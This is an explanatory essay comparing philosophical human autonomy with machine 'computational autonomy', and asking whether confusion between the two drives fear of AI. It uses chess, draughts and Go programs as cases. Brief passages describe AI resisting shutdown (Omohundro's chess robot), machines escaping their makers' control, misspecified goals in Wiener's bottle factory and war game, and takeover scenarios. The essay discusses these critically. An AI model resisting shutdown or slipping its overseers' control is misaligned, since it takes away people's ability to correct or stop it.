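# Autonomy in machines and in humans, and what the difference means for fear of autonomous AI

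## What "autonomous" means for a person and for a machine

Autonomy means self-government. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the ancient Greeks used the word for self-governing city-states and almost never for individual people. Modern philosophers applied it to persons. An autonomous person decides for herself how to act, so other people can ask her to answer for what she does. Engineers and computer scientists now also call a vacuum cleaner, a car or a weapon autonomous when it does its job without a human operator, and often its makers cannot predict exactly what it will do.

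People and some vacuum cleaners are both called autonomous, though hardly anyone would hold a vacuum cleaner to a promise. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2017) argued that this shared word does harm. People who hear that a machine is autonomous credit it with something like human autonomy, they argued, and much of the public fear of artificial intelligence (AI) grows out of that mistake. If they are right, plainer language would remove a good part of the fear, and AI researchers, who chose the word, bear some responsibility for it. But if people are afraid of something else about these machines, explaining the word will not reduce the fear. The argument may not apply equally to a draughts program and to the AI agents of 2026, which pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

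### Self-government in a person

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, put self-government at the centre of morality. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, he wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its *conception* of a law. He called this ability a will. Johnson and Verdicchio illustrate the contrast with a tree and a promise. The tree's leaves turn towards the sun according to a law of nature, but the tree has no conception of that law. Someone who keeps an inconvenient promise does so because of a rule they have in mind and could break.

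For Kant, the rule must also be the person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that, in his view, a free will still needs a law to guide its decisions, and only the will itself can impose that law. Autonomy is this act of imposing the moral law on oneself. The law's content therefore cannot depend on a particular person's desires or circumstances, so it must hold for everybody. This is why Kant commands people to act only on principles they could consistently will as universal law.

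Today, "autonomy" usually means something less demanding. Philosophers use *personal autonomy* for a trait that people can show in any part of life, including in choices that raise no moral question, such as what to study or whether to smoke. The most influential account of it comes from an essay on free will, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1971. Other writers later adopted the essay as a model of autonomy.

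Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be rid of, a first-order desire. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. His unwilling addict wants the drug, wants not to act on that craving, and takes the drug anyway. According to Pomona College's course notes on the essay, the addict's will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have. Frankfurt contrasted the addict with the wanton, who has no second-order volitions. The wanton acts on whichever desire is strongest and does not care which one it is. He may reason about how to get what he wants, but he never asks whether his desires are worth having. This matters for machines because a program can be extremely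 good at finding means to an end that somebody else has fixed.

Critics have objected that the word "identify" is unclear. If identifying with a desire means only admitting that one has it, an addict can identify with his addiction, so passing the test doesn't show that he is autonomous. If it means approving of the desire, the test is too strict, since people don't fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs. Critics have also objected that the second-level judgment may itself result from manipulation or self-deception. It would then need to be checked from a third level, the third from a fourth, and so on. Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher with a similar account, changed his view partly in response to objections of the first sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he stopped requiring that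 an autonomous person actually identify with her desires and instead required, among other things, that she be able to ask whether she does.

Philosophers who worry about the regress tend to add conditions on how the reflection came about, for instance that nobody distorted it. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) places Dworkin in this "procedural" camp and Frankfurt in a "structural" one. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) shows why this history matters. A person whose upbringing took away her ability to question her own attitudes might endorse everything she does, yet her "programmers" would be governing her.

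Having programmers does not by itself show that a computer cannot govern itself, because every human being's attitudes also have causes that he or she did not choose. Incompatibilists hold that such causes defeat self-government, but if those causes fully determine what people do, the argument counts against people as much as against machines. Other philosophers need a further difference between a person and a program, and they usually cite the abilities, already described, to step back from a motive, weigh it against reasons, and change it. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) separates two things that such accounts often fail to distinguish: agency, the ability to act on one's beliefs and values with meaningful options to choose from, and authenticity, which requires that the beliefs and values be one's own. It is much harder to say what would make a machine's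 values its own than to imagine a machine with many options.

Human autonomy is a person's capacity to decide, choose and act for reasons, and it is what makes the person answerable. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that only beings with autonomy can be expected to conform their behaviour to rules and laws. One reason, given in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, is that someone who can assess her basic desires critically, and revise them when she sees cause to, can take responsibility for having them. But a person may govern herself and still have no grasp of right and wrong, in which case she can do wrong without being to blame for it. Frankfurt also held that people can be morally responsible even when their will is not free, according to Oxford University Press's discussion questions on *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. So it is sensible to demand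 reasons from an autonomous being, but its autonomy doesn't settle whether it deserves blame on a given occasion.

### Self-operation in a machine

In AI, "autonomous" usually describes a system that works properly without direct human intervention. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports this usage and philosophers' complaint that it blurs the line between autonomy and automatic movement. The word "autonomy" contains the Greek word for law, whereas an automaton merely moves by itself in ways that someone else has determined.

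Johnson and Verdicchio find the same difficulty in a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. No one intervenes while it runs, but if that were enough for autonomy, almost all software would be autonomous. They argue that the program is not autonomous because its whole course of action was settled when the programmer wrote the code. Anyone who reads the code can work out what it will print.

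Their next example is a program that trades shares. It connects to a server and buys shares in the best company available. The programmer has coded all the criteria for "best", but which company meets them depends on data that arrive at run time, the period in which the program is executing. Now suppose that two companies tie for first place. The programmer could have provided for this in several ways:

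- The program sends a message to its user, and buys whatever the user picks.
- The program applies a coded rule, and takes the company that comes first in the alphabet, or the oldest, or the newest.
- The program generates a random number from 0 to 9, and buys from one company if the number is 4 or lower and from the other if it is 5 or higher.

Each version settles at least part of its course of action while it runs, unlike the prime-number printer. The version that sends a message needs a person at that moment, so Johnson and Verdicchio count it as less autonomous than the others. They therefore define an artefact as autonomous when its course of action is established at run time, without human intervention, based on conditions in its environment. In *AI Anxiety*, a shorter paper on the same theme, they call machine autonomy "computational autonomy".

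The definition includes nothing that Kant or Frankfurt cared about. Replacing the message to the user with a random number makes the trading program more autonomous by the engineers' measure, but no closer to governing itself. A person who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good shares has decided to leave the choice to the coin. In the program's case, the programmer made that decision, perhaps years before the tie came up.

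Machine autonomy also comes in degrees. If a device waters a garden at fixed times, its owners have to switch it off after heavy rain and start it by hand in a dry spell. A soil moisture sensor would remove both chores. With wheels and arms as well, the device could go round all the gardens in the area, check the soil in each, and carry water or turn on a nearby tap where the ground is dry. With each change, people have less to do and the device can do more. Johnson and Verdicchio measure autonomy by these two quantities. Their everyday example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. It follows no path written beforehand, because its software uses sensor data about the room to compute the next movement of its wheels.

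### Sources of unpredictability, and two limits

People buy a garden-watering robot so that they do not have to watch it. If they look out and the robot is gone, they can guess that it is watering somebody else's garden, but they cannot say whose. This is how Johnson and Verdicchio link autonomy to unpredictability. In their account, people cannot foresee what a machine will do because they do not know the input on which its operation depends.

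The ignorance can be of several kinds. With the trading program, it may be ignorance of the market. Someone who looked up every company and applied the same criteria could predict which shares the program would buy, provided the software had no fault. A tie settled by random number is harder to predict. The usual random-number generator applies a complicated function to a value from the computer's clock, and its output looks patternless to anyone who does not know the function. Even a programmer who knows the function needs the time at which the generator started, to the millisecond. That information exists, but the programmer almost never has it. In a third kind of case, the information needed for a prediction does not exist. A generator can send single photons at a half-silvered mirror and record which way each one goes. Quantum mechanics governs that event, so nobody can predict the result,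 however much they know about the device.

Calling a machine "unpredictable" is incomplete without saying who is trying to predict it and what they know. A Roomba's owner, who has never seen its code, knows less about how it works than the engineer who wrote it, but even the engineer may be unable to say where the robot will be in ten minutes. In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio write that one sense in which people call programs autonomous is that their designers can't predict what they will do. They mention AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, whose moves surprised the people who built it.

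But they describe two limits on a machine's autonomy. Its designers choose what it can take in, so a robot with a temperature sensor and no light sensor will never respond to light. The designers also fix what it can do, through its moving parts and the operations in its program. Someone may have no idea where a Roomba is heading and still be certain that it will not climb the wall or fly, because it has no parts for either. Someone who searched its code and found no operation for computing the square root of 2 could be equally certain that it will never compute it.

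Johnson and Verdicchio hold that learning does not remove these limits. They imagine a Roomba with a camera that stores pictures of objects too big for its intake and registers its owner's complaint when it swallows a piece of Lego. Its behaviour would change over the months, but only within the bounds of its program and hardware. They also discuss a real chatbot, which Microsoft put on Twitter and had to withdraw when it began repeating racial slurs it had picked up from users. Microsoft had not foreseen the slurs, but only the content of the tweets was unexpected; the bot did not learn to do something other than tweet, such as get into someone's internet banking. They add that better testing, or closer monitoring in its first days, might have prevented even the slurs.

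The two limits are real, but how much they reassure us depends on the machine. A Roomba's wheels allow so little that "it will stay within its bounds" is nearly the same as "it will do no serious harm". The first statement is also true of a program that can send any message or type any command on a computer with an internet connection, but it means little there because the bounds include most of what a person could do at that keyboard. Johnson and Verdicchio say that a machine can act only if its memory holds an instruction to do so, but they allow that the instruction may have got there through machine learning, in which case no one need have written it or known of it. Their argument rules out a machine that invents actions from nothing, but it doesn't show that the makers know which actions their machine has available or which of them it will take.

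### The confusion claim

If machine autonomy is as modest as this, why would anyone be afraid of it? Johnson and Verdicchio answer that people who do not know how computers work have only the human notion to go on. Laid out step by step, their explanation runs like this:

1. A person hears that a machine is autonomous.
2. The person infers that the machine has a will, and interests of its own that affect how it behaves.
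3. The person concludes that programming cannot hold such a machine to specified behaviour.
4. The person becomes afraid that it will act unpredictably, in ways that serve its own interests.

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that experts make this mistake as well as laypeople. They describe a "slip from metaphor to sameness", in which a writer first uses a word such as "goal" or "drive" as shorthand for something in a computer and then reasons as if the computer had goals or drives in the human sense. Their main example is the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's thought experiment about a chess robot that resists being switched off.

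This is a claim about how people think, but Johnson and Verdicchio support it by analysing concepts and quoting a few authors who write about future AI. Neither paper contains a survey or an experiment. Spiegel also says that the ambiguity of "autonomy" can fuel fears and hopes, without measuring either. The claim may still be true, but each step needs its own evidence. To test the second step, researchers could tell one group that a machine is "autonomous", describe the same machine to another group without using the word, and ask both groups whether it has intentions. To test the later steps, they would have to find out whether the people who see a will in the machine are also the ones who doubt that its makers can control it, and whether they are the ones who are frightened.

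The third step is shaky even as reasoning. People have wills, yet laws, contracts and habits keep most of them fairly predictable most of the time. A machine with no will may still escape its makers' control because they made an error or tested too little. A person can also fear a machine without thinking it has a will. They need only learn that its makers cannot foresee what it will do, and notice that it controls something dangerous. Someone who is afraid for those reasons has not confused anything. If most frightened people reasoned this way, the claim that confusion explains their fear would be false, even though the distinction between the two kinds of autonomy would stand.

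A deeper objection comes from computationalism, the view that human mental processes are themselves computations, which a computer could in principle reproduce. If so, human and machine autonomy may turn out to differ only in complexity. Johnson and Verdicchio grant that nobody has entirely refuted this view, but reply that nobody has proved it either. This reply is in tension with their earlier statement that human autonomy is clearly not the same as computational autonomy. Spiegel, by contrast, concludes that the line between autonomy and automatism is fluid, since learning algorithms run more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does. The confusion claim can hold either way, because it depends only on the premise that the machines people fear now do not have wills. It may not hold for machines that nobody has built yet.

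### Sociotechnical blindness

The second half of Johnson and Verdicchio's diagnosis is that people overlook the humans and institutions around a program. They distinguish a computational artefact, which is a program and any hardware it runs on, from an AI *system*, which also includes the people who launch, supervise, repair and use the artefact and the institutions in which they do so. A trading program is an artefact, and it can buy and sell shares only because a stock exchange exists, firms issue the shares, and people recognise a certain change in a computer's memory as a sale. A military drone's program may select its targets, but officers decide when to launch it, in what conditions and with what initial instructions, and its strike counts as an act of war because governments treat it as one.

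Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking all these people and their decisions, which makes it seem that technology appears and continues to operate on its own. They compare some scenarios of an AI takeover to a stock exchange where trading bots keep dealing after the last human investor has lost interest and the companies behind the shares have gone. They also object that such scenarios skip the steps leading up to the takeover. People would have to fund the research, choose the hardware, write the parameters and connect the result to the world, and they could choose otherwise at each step.

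The blindness makes a machine look less predictable than it is, because people who forget the designers also forget the limits the designers set. It also lets people avoid blame. Johnson and Verdicchio use this point to argue against the idea of a "responsibility gap", where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. They consider releasing a machine that can hurt people to be a human act.

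In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio still hold that fear is justified, but they want it directed at the people who invest in AI, design it, build it into institutions, and decide when it has been tested enough. These people may be negligent because the promised benefits of automation are large, and they may build AI that serves some groups at the expense of others. The paper also accepts that "inadequately bounded" AI can go out of human control, that this possibility is already quite real for certain systems, and that switching the machines off will be more disruptive the more people depend on them.

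That is a considerable concession, because a machine that escapes control through someone's carelessness in setting its bounds is dangerous whether or not anyone thinks it has a will. A person standing near it has reason to fear both the machine and the manager who approved it. Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to watch the humans is sound guidance on who should answer for the danger and who could have prevented it, but it is much less help in judging how large the danger is.

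### Questions to put to each case

The argument so far yields four questions that one can ask about any machine that people have called autonomous.

- What was unpredictable, and to whom? A user who has never seen the code, a designer who lacks one fact about the input, and an engineer who cannot tell what a learning program has learned are ignorant of different things, and more observation or testing would help some of them more than others.
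- Who set the goal? It may have been a programmer, a user or a commanding officer. If the machine worked out intermediate aims on the way to that goal, one should ask whether anyone had looked at those.
- Did anyone credit the machine with a will? The confusion claim predicts that frightened people did. Evidence for this would be something that they said or wrote, or their answers in an experiment. The bare fact that they used the word "autonomous" is not enough, because engineers use it every day without meaning anything of the sort.
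- Would the fear survive a plain description? Take out "autonomous", "wants" and "decides", and state what the machine takes in, what it can do, who can stop it and how quickly. Someone who was afraid that a Roomba had designs on the household should feel better on hearing that it computes the movements of its wheels from what its sensors detect. If the description itself is alarming, the word was not the cause.

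## Chess and draughts programs that outplayed their makers

Johnson and Verdicchio's account of unpredictability is easiest to check in board games, because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can only make legal moves. Programs for chess, draughts (checkers) and Go have still surprised and beaten the people who wrote them. As early as 1960, a well-known mathematician took this as a warning about machines in general.

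### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Many people have thought that a computer cannot surprise its programmer, since it only carries out instructions. They often cite Ada Lovelace, who in the 1840s published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated this as an objection to his view that a digital computer might one day pass for a human in a typed conversation. He noticed that people tend to add an "only" that Lovelace did not write, and say that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order.

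Turing thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He answered from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that this was largely because he calculated in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the experiment.

Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, finds this reply too quick. In her view, a "surprise" can be an event that somebody merely failed to anticipate, such as a misjudged voltage, or one that makes people reconsider how they understand the world or their place in it.

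Turing had a better argument than the anecdote, which was that knowing a fact doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from it. Working out the consequences takes labour, and the result can surprise even the person who wrote down the premises. People who think that machines can't surprise anyone overlook this, a fallacy to which Turing said philosophers and mathematicians are particularly subject.

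Turing also set up a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. His challenge shows that a small program can baffle people who see only its inputs and outputs, but a chess program can baffle even an author who knows every line of its code.

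### How a chess program finds its move

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out the basic design for a chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Chess has no element of chance once the players have drawn colours, and each player knows every previous move. In every position, therefore, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. In principle, a machine could find out which by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. But Shannon calculated that, with about 30 legal moves in a typical position and about 40 moves a side in a game, there are some 10¹²⁰ lines. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

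So the program looks a few moves ahead, stops, and estimates. Shannon's estimate, which he called an evaluation function, adds up White's material, subtracts Black's, and makes some small corrections:

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − ½(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + ΔM/10

Each Δ is White's number minus Black's, so ΔQ is +1 when White is a queen ahead. K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count weak pawns (doubled, backward and isolated), and M is the number of legal moves. The king gets 200 points so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Shannon described the half point and the tenth of a point as his own rough estimates.

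The program also assumes that its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose it has three moves and the opponent has two replies to each. The program looks two half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and scores the six resulting positions by how good they are for the program.

| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Worst case |
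|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +5 | −6 | −6 |

Move C offers the biggest payoff, but only if the opponent blunders. The program picks B because B's worst case is better than the worst cases of the other two moves. Game theorists call this procedure minimax. It finds the minimum payoff over the opponent's replies to each move, then chooses the move with the highest minimum.

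Now suppose the program looks one half-move further. The −2 after move A might belong to a position in which the opponent has just captured a knight and the program can capture a knight in return. With the recapture included, that line is worth +1. If the other five scores stay the same, A's worst case is now +1, and the program plays A instead of B, even though the position on the board hasn't changed. Shannon illustrated the same problem with an exchange of queens. Halfway through it, one side is briefly a queen ahead, and a program that stopped there to count would badly misjudge the position.

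Anyone can do this on paper with six positions. A commonly used average for chess is 35 legal moves a turn, slightly more than Shannon's figure, so six half-moves give 35⁶ lines, or about 1.8 billion. A programmer who checked one line a second without a break would need about 58 years to find out which move the program will make. Programmers can skip lines that cannot affect the choice, but they generally use the time saved to search deeper.

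### A known program and a known board

Johnson and Verdicchio attribute unpredictability to ignorance of the input, such as the state of the market or the reading on a computer's clock. But a chess programmer who has the code and can see the board still can't say what his program will play, because he doesn't have the result of the calculation, and the only practical way to get it is to run the program.

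Their account applies to a whole game, since nobody knows what the opponent will do, but not to a single move. The program's author can predict a move perfectly by running a second copy of the program beforehand, provided that both copies search equally far. But he gets no answer until the copy has finished the same search, and even then he may have no idea why the move is good.

Shannon imagined a game between two players of unlimited intellect. They would draw colours and look at the pieces for a moment, and then one would resign or offer a draw. A chess program could not surprise either player. It surprises its author because he calculates slowly, and knowing more about the world would not help him much.

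This kind of unpredictability has little to do with autonomy. Johnson and Verdicchio did not count their prime-number printer as autonomous. If it printed the first hundred billion primes instead of the first hundred, the programmer could no longer say what the last line would be without running the program or looking the answer up, but he would have determined what the program does just as completely as before.

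A programmer who cannot foresee a program's moves can still control it. Shannon wrote in *Scientific American* in February 1950 that a chess machine might well defeat its designer, and that a designer who was annoyed enough could easily weaken its play by changing the program. He would be no better at foreseeing its next move, but he would win more games. A public quarrel in 1960 was partly about whether a maker who can no longer predict a machine also loses the ability to alter it.

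### Samuel's draughts program

Shannon thought the chief weakness of his chess machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a draughts program in the 1950s that did. Draughts is a smaller game than chess, but it still offers about 10⁴⁰ choices, according to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), written for the business magazine *Fortune*. Samuel's program therefore also had to look a limited distance ahead and score the positions it reached. Burck described two learning routines, one that stored past positions with their outcomes and one that improved how the program scored positions.

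The score was again a weighted sum of features, such as mobility and holding certain squares. Samuel supplied the list of features and let the program find most of the weights, using a method he explained in a 1959 paper. The program first scored a position from its features alone. Then it searched several moves ahead and used minimax to carry a second score back to the same position. The second score was usually more reliable because it took the next few moves into account. If the first score was +2 and the second +5, the gap suggested that the weights undervalued something on the board. The program tracked which features tended to go with first scores that were too low and raised their weights, and it lowered the weights of features that went with scores that were too high.

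Samuel had one copy of the program make these adjustments while it played against another copy whose weights stayed fixed. When the first copy won, the second took on its weights, and they played again. He reported that eight or ten hours of this were enough for the program to play better than he did. Burck wrote that by 1964 the program consistently beat Samuel.

Samuel knew the learning procedure, because he had written it and it never changed, and he could print out the weights whenever he liked. But he could not predict which weights the program would arrive at, or which moves they would lead to. Turing had already addressed how a machine can change its rules when its rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He wrote that the rules that change are minor, short-lived ones, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Samuel attributed his defeats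 to the machine's memory, accuracy and speed, which allowed it, in Burck's summary, to make in a few seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a man years.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He wrote that people often take this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, and so they laugh off the danger.

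Wiener used draughts as part of his evidence. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the learning machines were markedly better than the people who had programmed them, so he concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He acknowledged that the list of features was rigid and that the machines were clumsy in the endgame because they applied the same strategy there as in the middle of the game. But he reported that people who had played against them found them original in their tactics and even in the detailed weighting of their strategy.

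The draughts evidence alone doesn't justify so strong a phrase. Samuel lost some games, but he could have switched the machine off during any of them. Wiener also argued that machines work so fast that people may understand what one is doing only after it has finished, when criticism is useless. He added that a machine follows the purpose people put into it, which may differ from the one they intended. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points in a war the country did not survive, if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted.

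Samuel replied in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the main part of his reply. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, and it "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, according to Samuel, is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

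Samuel was right that his program had no will. But he also repeated the claim Wiener had attacked, that nothing comes out which has not been put in, and that claim is ambiguous. It is true if it means that the program's moves follow from its code, its past games and the position on the board. But Samuel had given his program a way to beat him that he could not have described, so the claim is false if it means that the programmer knows what he has put in.

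The bottle factory and war game examples don't require the machine to have a will either. The factory owner's own instruction ruins him. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" offer little reassurance, because a program can follow sound rules and still derive an intermediate aim that nobody has examined.

Samuel had better grounds for objecting to another part of the essay, where Wiener compared the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating a duller Roman master, and wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. A slave has interests of his own, so a reader who takes the comparison literally will assume that the machine does too. Johnson and Verdicchio warn against this mistake of treating things compared in a metaphor as if they were the same.

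The last step of Samuel's reply is weaker than he supposed, because some of his colleagues accepted the option he found absurd. Burck reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI, argued that a human being is no more and no less determinate than a computer. Samuel himself allowed one apparent exception to his rule that people would stay in control. They might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

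Wiener's view in 1952 had been much closer to Samuel's. Samuel (1981), reviewing Wiener's earlier paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery", quoted him as writing in 1952 that the danger of machines did not come from "an independent will"; they were merely "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this still valid, and complained that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He attributed Wiener's earlier calm to the belief that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain.

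Still, most of the 1960 essay fits the 1952 formula. The bottle factory is a good example of human stupidity in material form. Wiener now thought machines could do more, and do it faster, so he also thought a stupid instruction could cause more harm. That is a sensible reason to be more afraid, and it doesn't require believing that machines have a will.

Wiener was still giving such reasons in February 1964, when he told an interviewer in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that machines would not declare war unless people created a setup by which they would. He added that if people let machines become smarter than they were, it would be suicide, not assassination by the machine. He also said that the draughts machine had systematically beaten its inventor only "until he learned a little more about checkers". This is hard to reconcile with Burck's report, eight months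 later, that the program consistently beat Samuel. If Wiener's version is right, Samuel regained the advantage by studying the game, and "escape" was too strong a word for what had happened.

It is hard to tell what the wider public was afraid of. Burck listed three fears in 1964, which were that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become so intelligent as to leave people in a humiliating position, and that people would hand over important moral and social decisions to them. None of these fears requires a machine with a will. But *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes films of the period in which machines do have one, such as *Colossus* (1970), where a computer develops an independent intelligence, takes over the world and enslaves humanity. A journalist's list and a film plot are poor substitutes for asking people, but they are consistent with two kinds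 of fear existing side by side. The confusion claim would explain only the fear of machines with a will.

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 some of Wiener's friends expected a program of master strength in 10 to 25 years. IBM's Deep Blue became the first machine to beat a reigning world champion in a match when it defeated Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in New York in May 1997. It combined tree search with an evaluation function, as Shannon had proposed, and used special chips to examine up to about 200 million positions a second.

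Samuel had said that a championship chess program would win as his draughts program did, by memory, accuracy and speed, and Deep Blue largely did. None of the engineers who built it could have given Kasparov a serious game. Kasparov found its play in the second game so unlike a computer's that he suspected a strong human player had intervened, and he asked to see the machine's records. The confusion claim predicts that a person in his position will imagine that the machine has a will, but Kasparov suspected a person instead. He was one man under great strain, so his reaction proves little, but it does show that someone can be surprised by a machine without believing that it has a mind.

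AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, fits Samuel's picture less well. Go has about 250 legal moves a turn, so six half-moves give some 240 trillion lines, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position. DeepMind's researchers used neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of weights adjusted in training. One network learned from records of human games to estimate how likely a strong player was to make each possible move. Another learned from games the program had played against itself to estimate who would win from a given position. A tree search combined the two networks' estimates.

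In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it played a move that hardly any professional would have chosen. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be strong. David Silver, who led the research, later checked the program's figures and found that it had estimated the probability of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000.

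The one-in-10,000 figure is the first network's estimate of how likely a human player would be to choose the move. It doesn't measure how good the move was or how likely it was to succeed. AlphaGo's search explored the move anyway and found that it led to promising positions, so the program played it.

Nobody at DeepMind had written the move into AlphaGo or knew that it was there to find. They knew less about how their program made its choices than Samuel knew about his. He had chosen the features that his program weighted and could name them, whereas AlphaGo had millions of unnamed weights, and reading them would not have explained why it played on the fifth line. Samuel held that instructing a machine in intelligence takes a higher order of understanding than the machine has. AlphaGo's makers understood training very well, but their program played Go much better than they understood it.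 Turing came closer in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside.

Move 37 was also a surprise, at least for Go players, in the fuller sense that Delacroix found missing from Turing's anecdote, because it made them reconsider what they thought they knew about the game. Professionals later studied AlphaGo's games and borrowed from them.

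All this happened well within the two limits that Johnson and Verdicchio describe. AlphaGo could name one of at most 361 points on a grid, and a man sitting opposite Lee then placed the stone. Nobody who hears the program described this way has any reason to fear it. The machine in Wiener's war example, described just as plainly, is a program that is connected to weapons and selects, faster than anyone can check, whichever action scores best under a rule that somebody wrote down. Leaving out the words "autonomous" and "intelligent" does not make that description less alarming.

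### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The people who built Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they had good reason to think that it would play well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, discussed this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). If the programmers could have worked out every move themselves, they could have played as well against Kasparov as Deep Blue did. To build a machine that played better than they could, they had to give up knowing its moves in advance, but they could still have justified confidence about the outcome of the game.

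Predicting all of the winner's moves in a chess game can be far harder than predicting who will win. Suppose an observer guesses each of the winner's forty moves correctly half the time, which would be a very good rate. He will get the whole sequence right about once in a trillion games, yet he might name the winner correctly nineteen times out of twenty. Each move is even harder to predict when a program picks legal moves at random, but everyone would correctly predict that the program will lose to Kasparov. So one can infer almost nothing about the outcome from the fact that a machine's moves are surprising. To forecast the outcome, one has to know what result the machine's moves tend towards and how good it is at reaching that result.

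Such a forecast needs evidence, and it can be wrong about a single game. Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 match, and Lee won the fourth game of his. Chess and Go results are also unusually easy to forecast, because the rules define winning exactly and there are thousands of past games to judge a player's strength by. A factory manager or an army commander has neither advantage.

People who want the result a machine is good at reaching can be comfortable not knowing what it will do to get there. DeepMind's researchers did not need to foresee move 37 to be pleased with it. Wiener's factory owner has more reason to worry, because his machine is very good at producing bottles he cannot sell. He can predict that there will be too many bottles, but if he cuts off one supply of sand to prevent this, he cannot predict what a sufficiently capable machine will do next, for the same reason that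 Deep Blue's engineers could not predict its next move against Kasparov.

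## Whether a chess program chooses its moves

People watching computer chess often say that a program chose to give up a knight. They may be speaking loosely, or they may mean that the program did roughly what a human player does. Johnson and Verdicchio count choosing as part of human autonomy. If a program really does choose, even a little, then human and machine autonomy may differ only in degree. In that case, someone who attributes human autonomy to a machine would be exaggerating rather than confusing two unrelated things.

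A simple chess program is enough to test this. As Shannon proposed, it lists its legal moves, looks six half-moves ahead along each, and plays the move with the best worst case. If two moves tie, it plays the one listed first. It has no random element and doesn't learn, so it always plays the same move in the same position.

### Why unpredictability is not enough

A chess program's author usually can't foresee its moves, which can look like a sort of freedom. In *A Turing test for free will*, Seth Lloyd (2013) argues that people feel free for a similar reason, because they don't know what they will decide until they have thought it through. He defines a "decider" as anything that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision, so even a thermostat counts. He adapts a theorem from computer science to show that no general method can always predict deciders as fast as they decide.

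The proof supposes that such a method exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Number all the deciders, and number all the yes-or-no questions someone could put to them.
2. Build a new decider called Contrary. Given question 12, it uses the method to predict how decider 12 will answer question 12, and then gives the opposite answer. It does the same for every other number.
3. The method is fast and reversing an answer takes almost no time, so Contrary is a fast decider too and has a number of its own, say 57.
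4. Ask Contrary question 57. It predicts its own answer and gives the opposite, so the prediction was wrong.

Any general method that always predicts decisions correctly must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider does. Lloyd applies this to deciders predicting their own decisions, and concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". A related argument, from Turing's work on whether a computation will ever stop, shows that no method can determine for every decider with unlimited time whether it will reach a decision at all.

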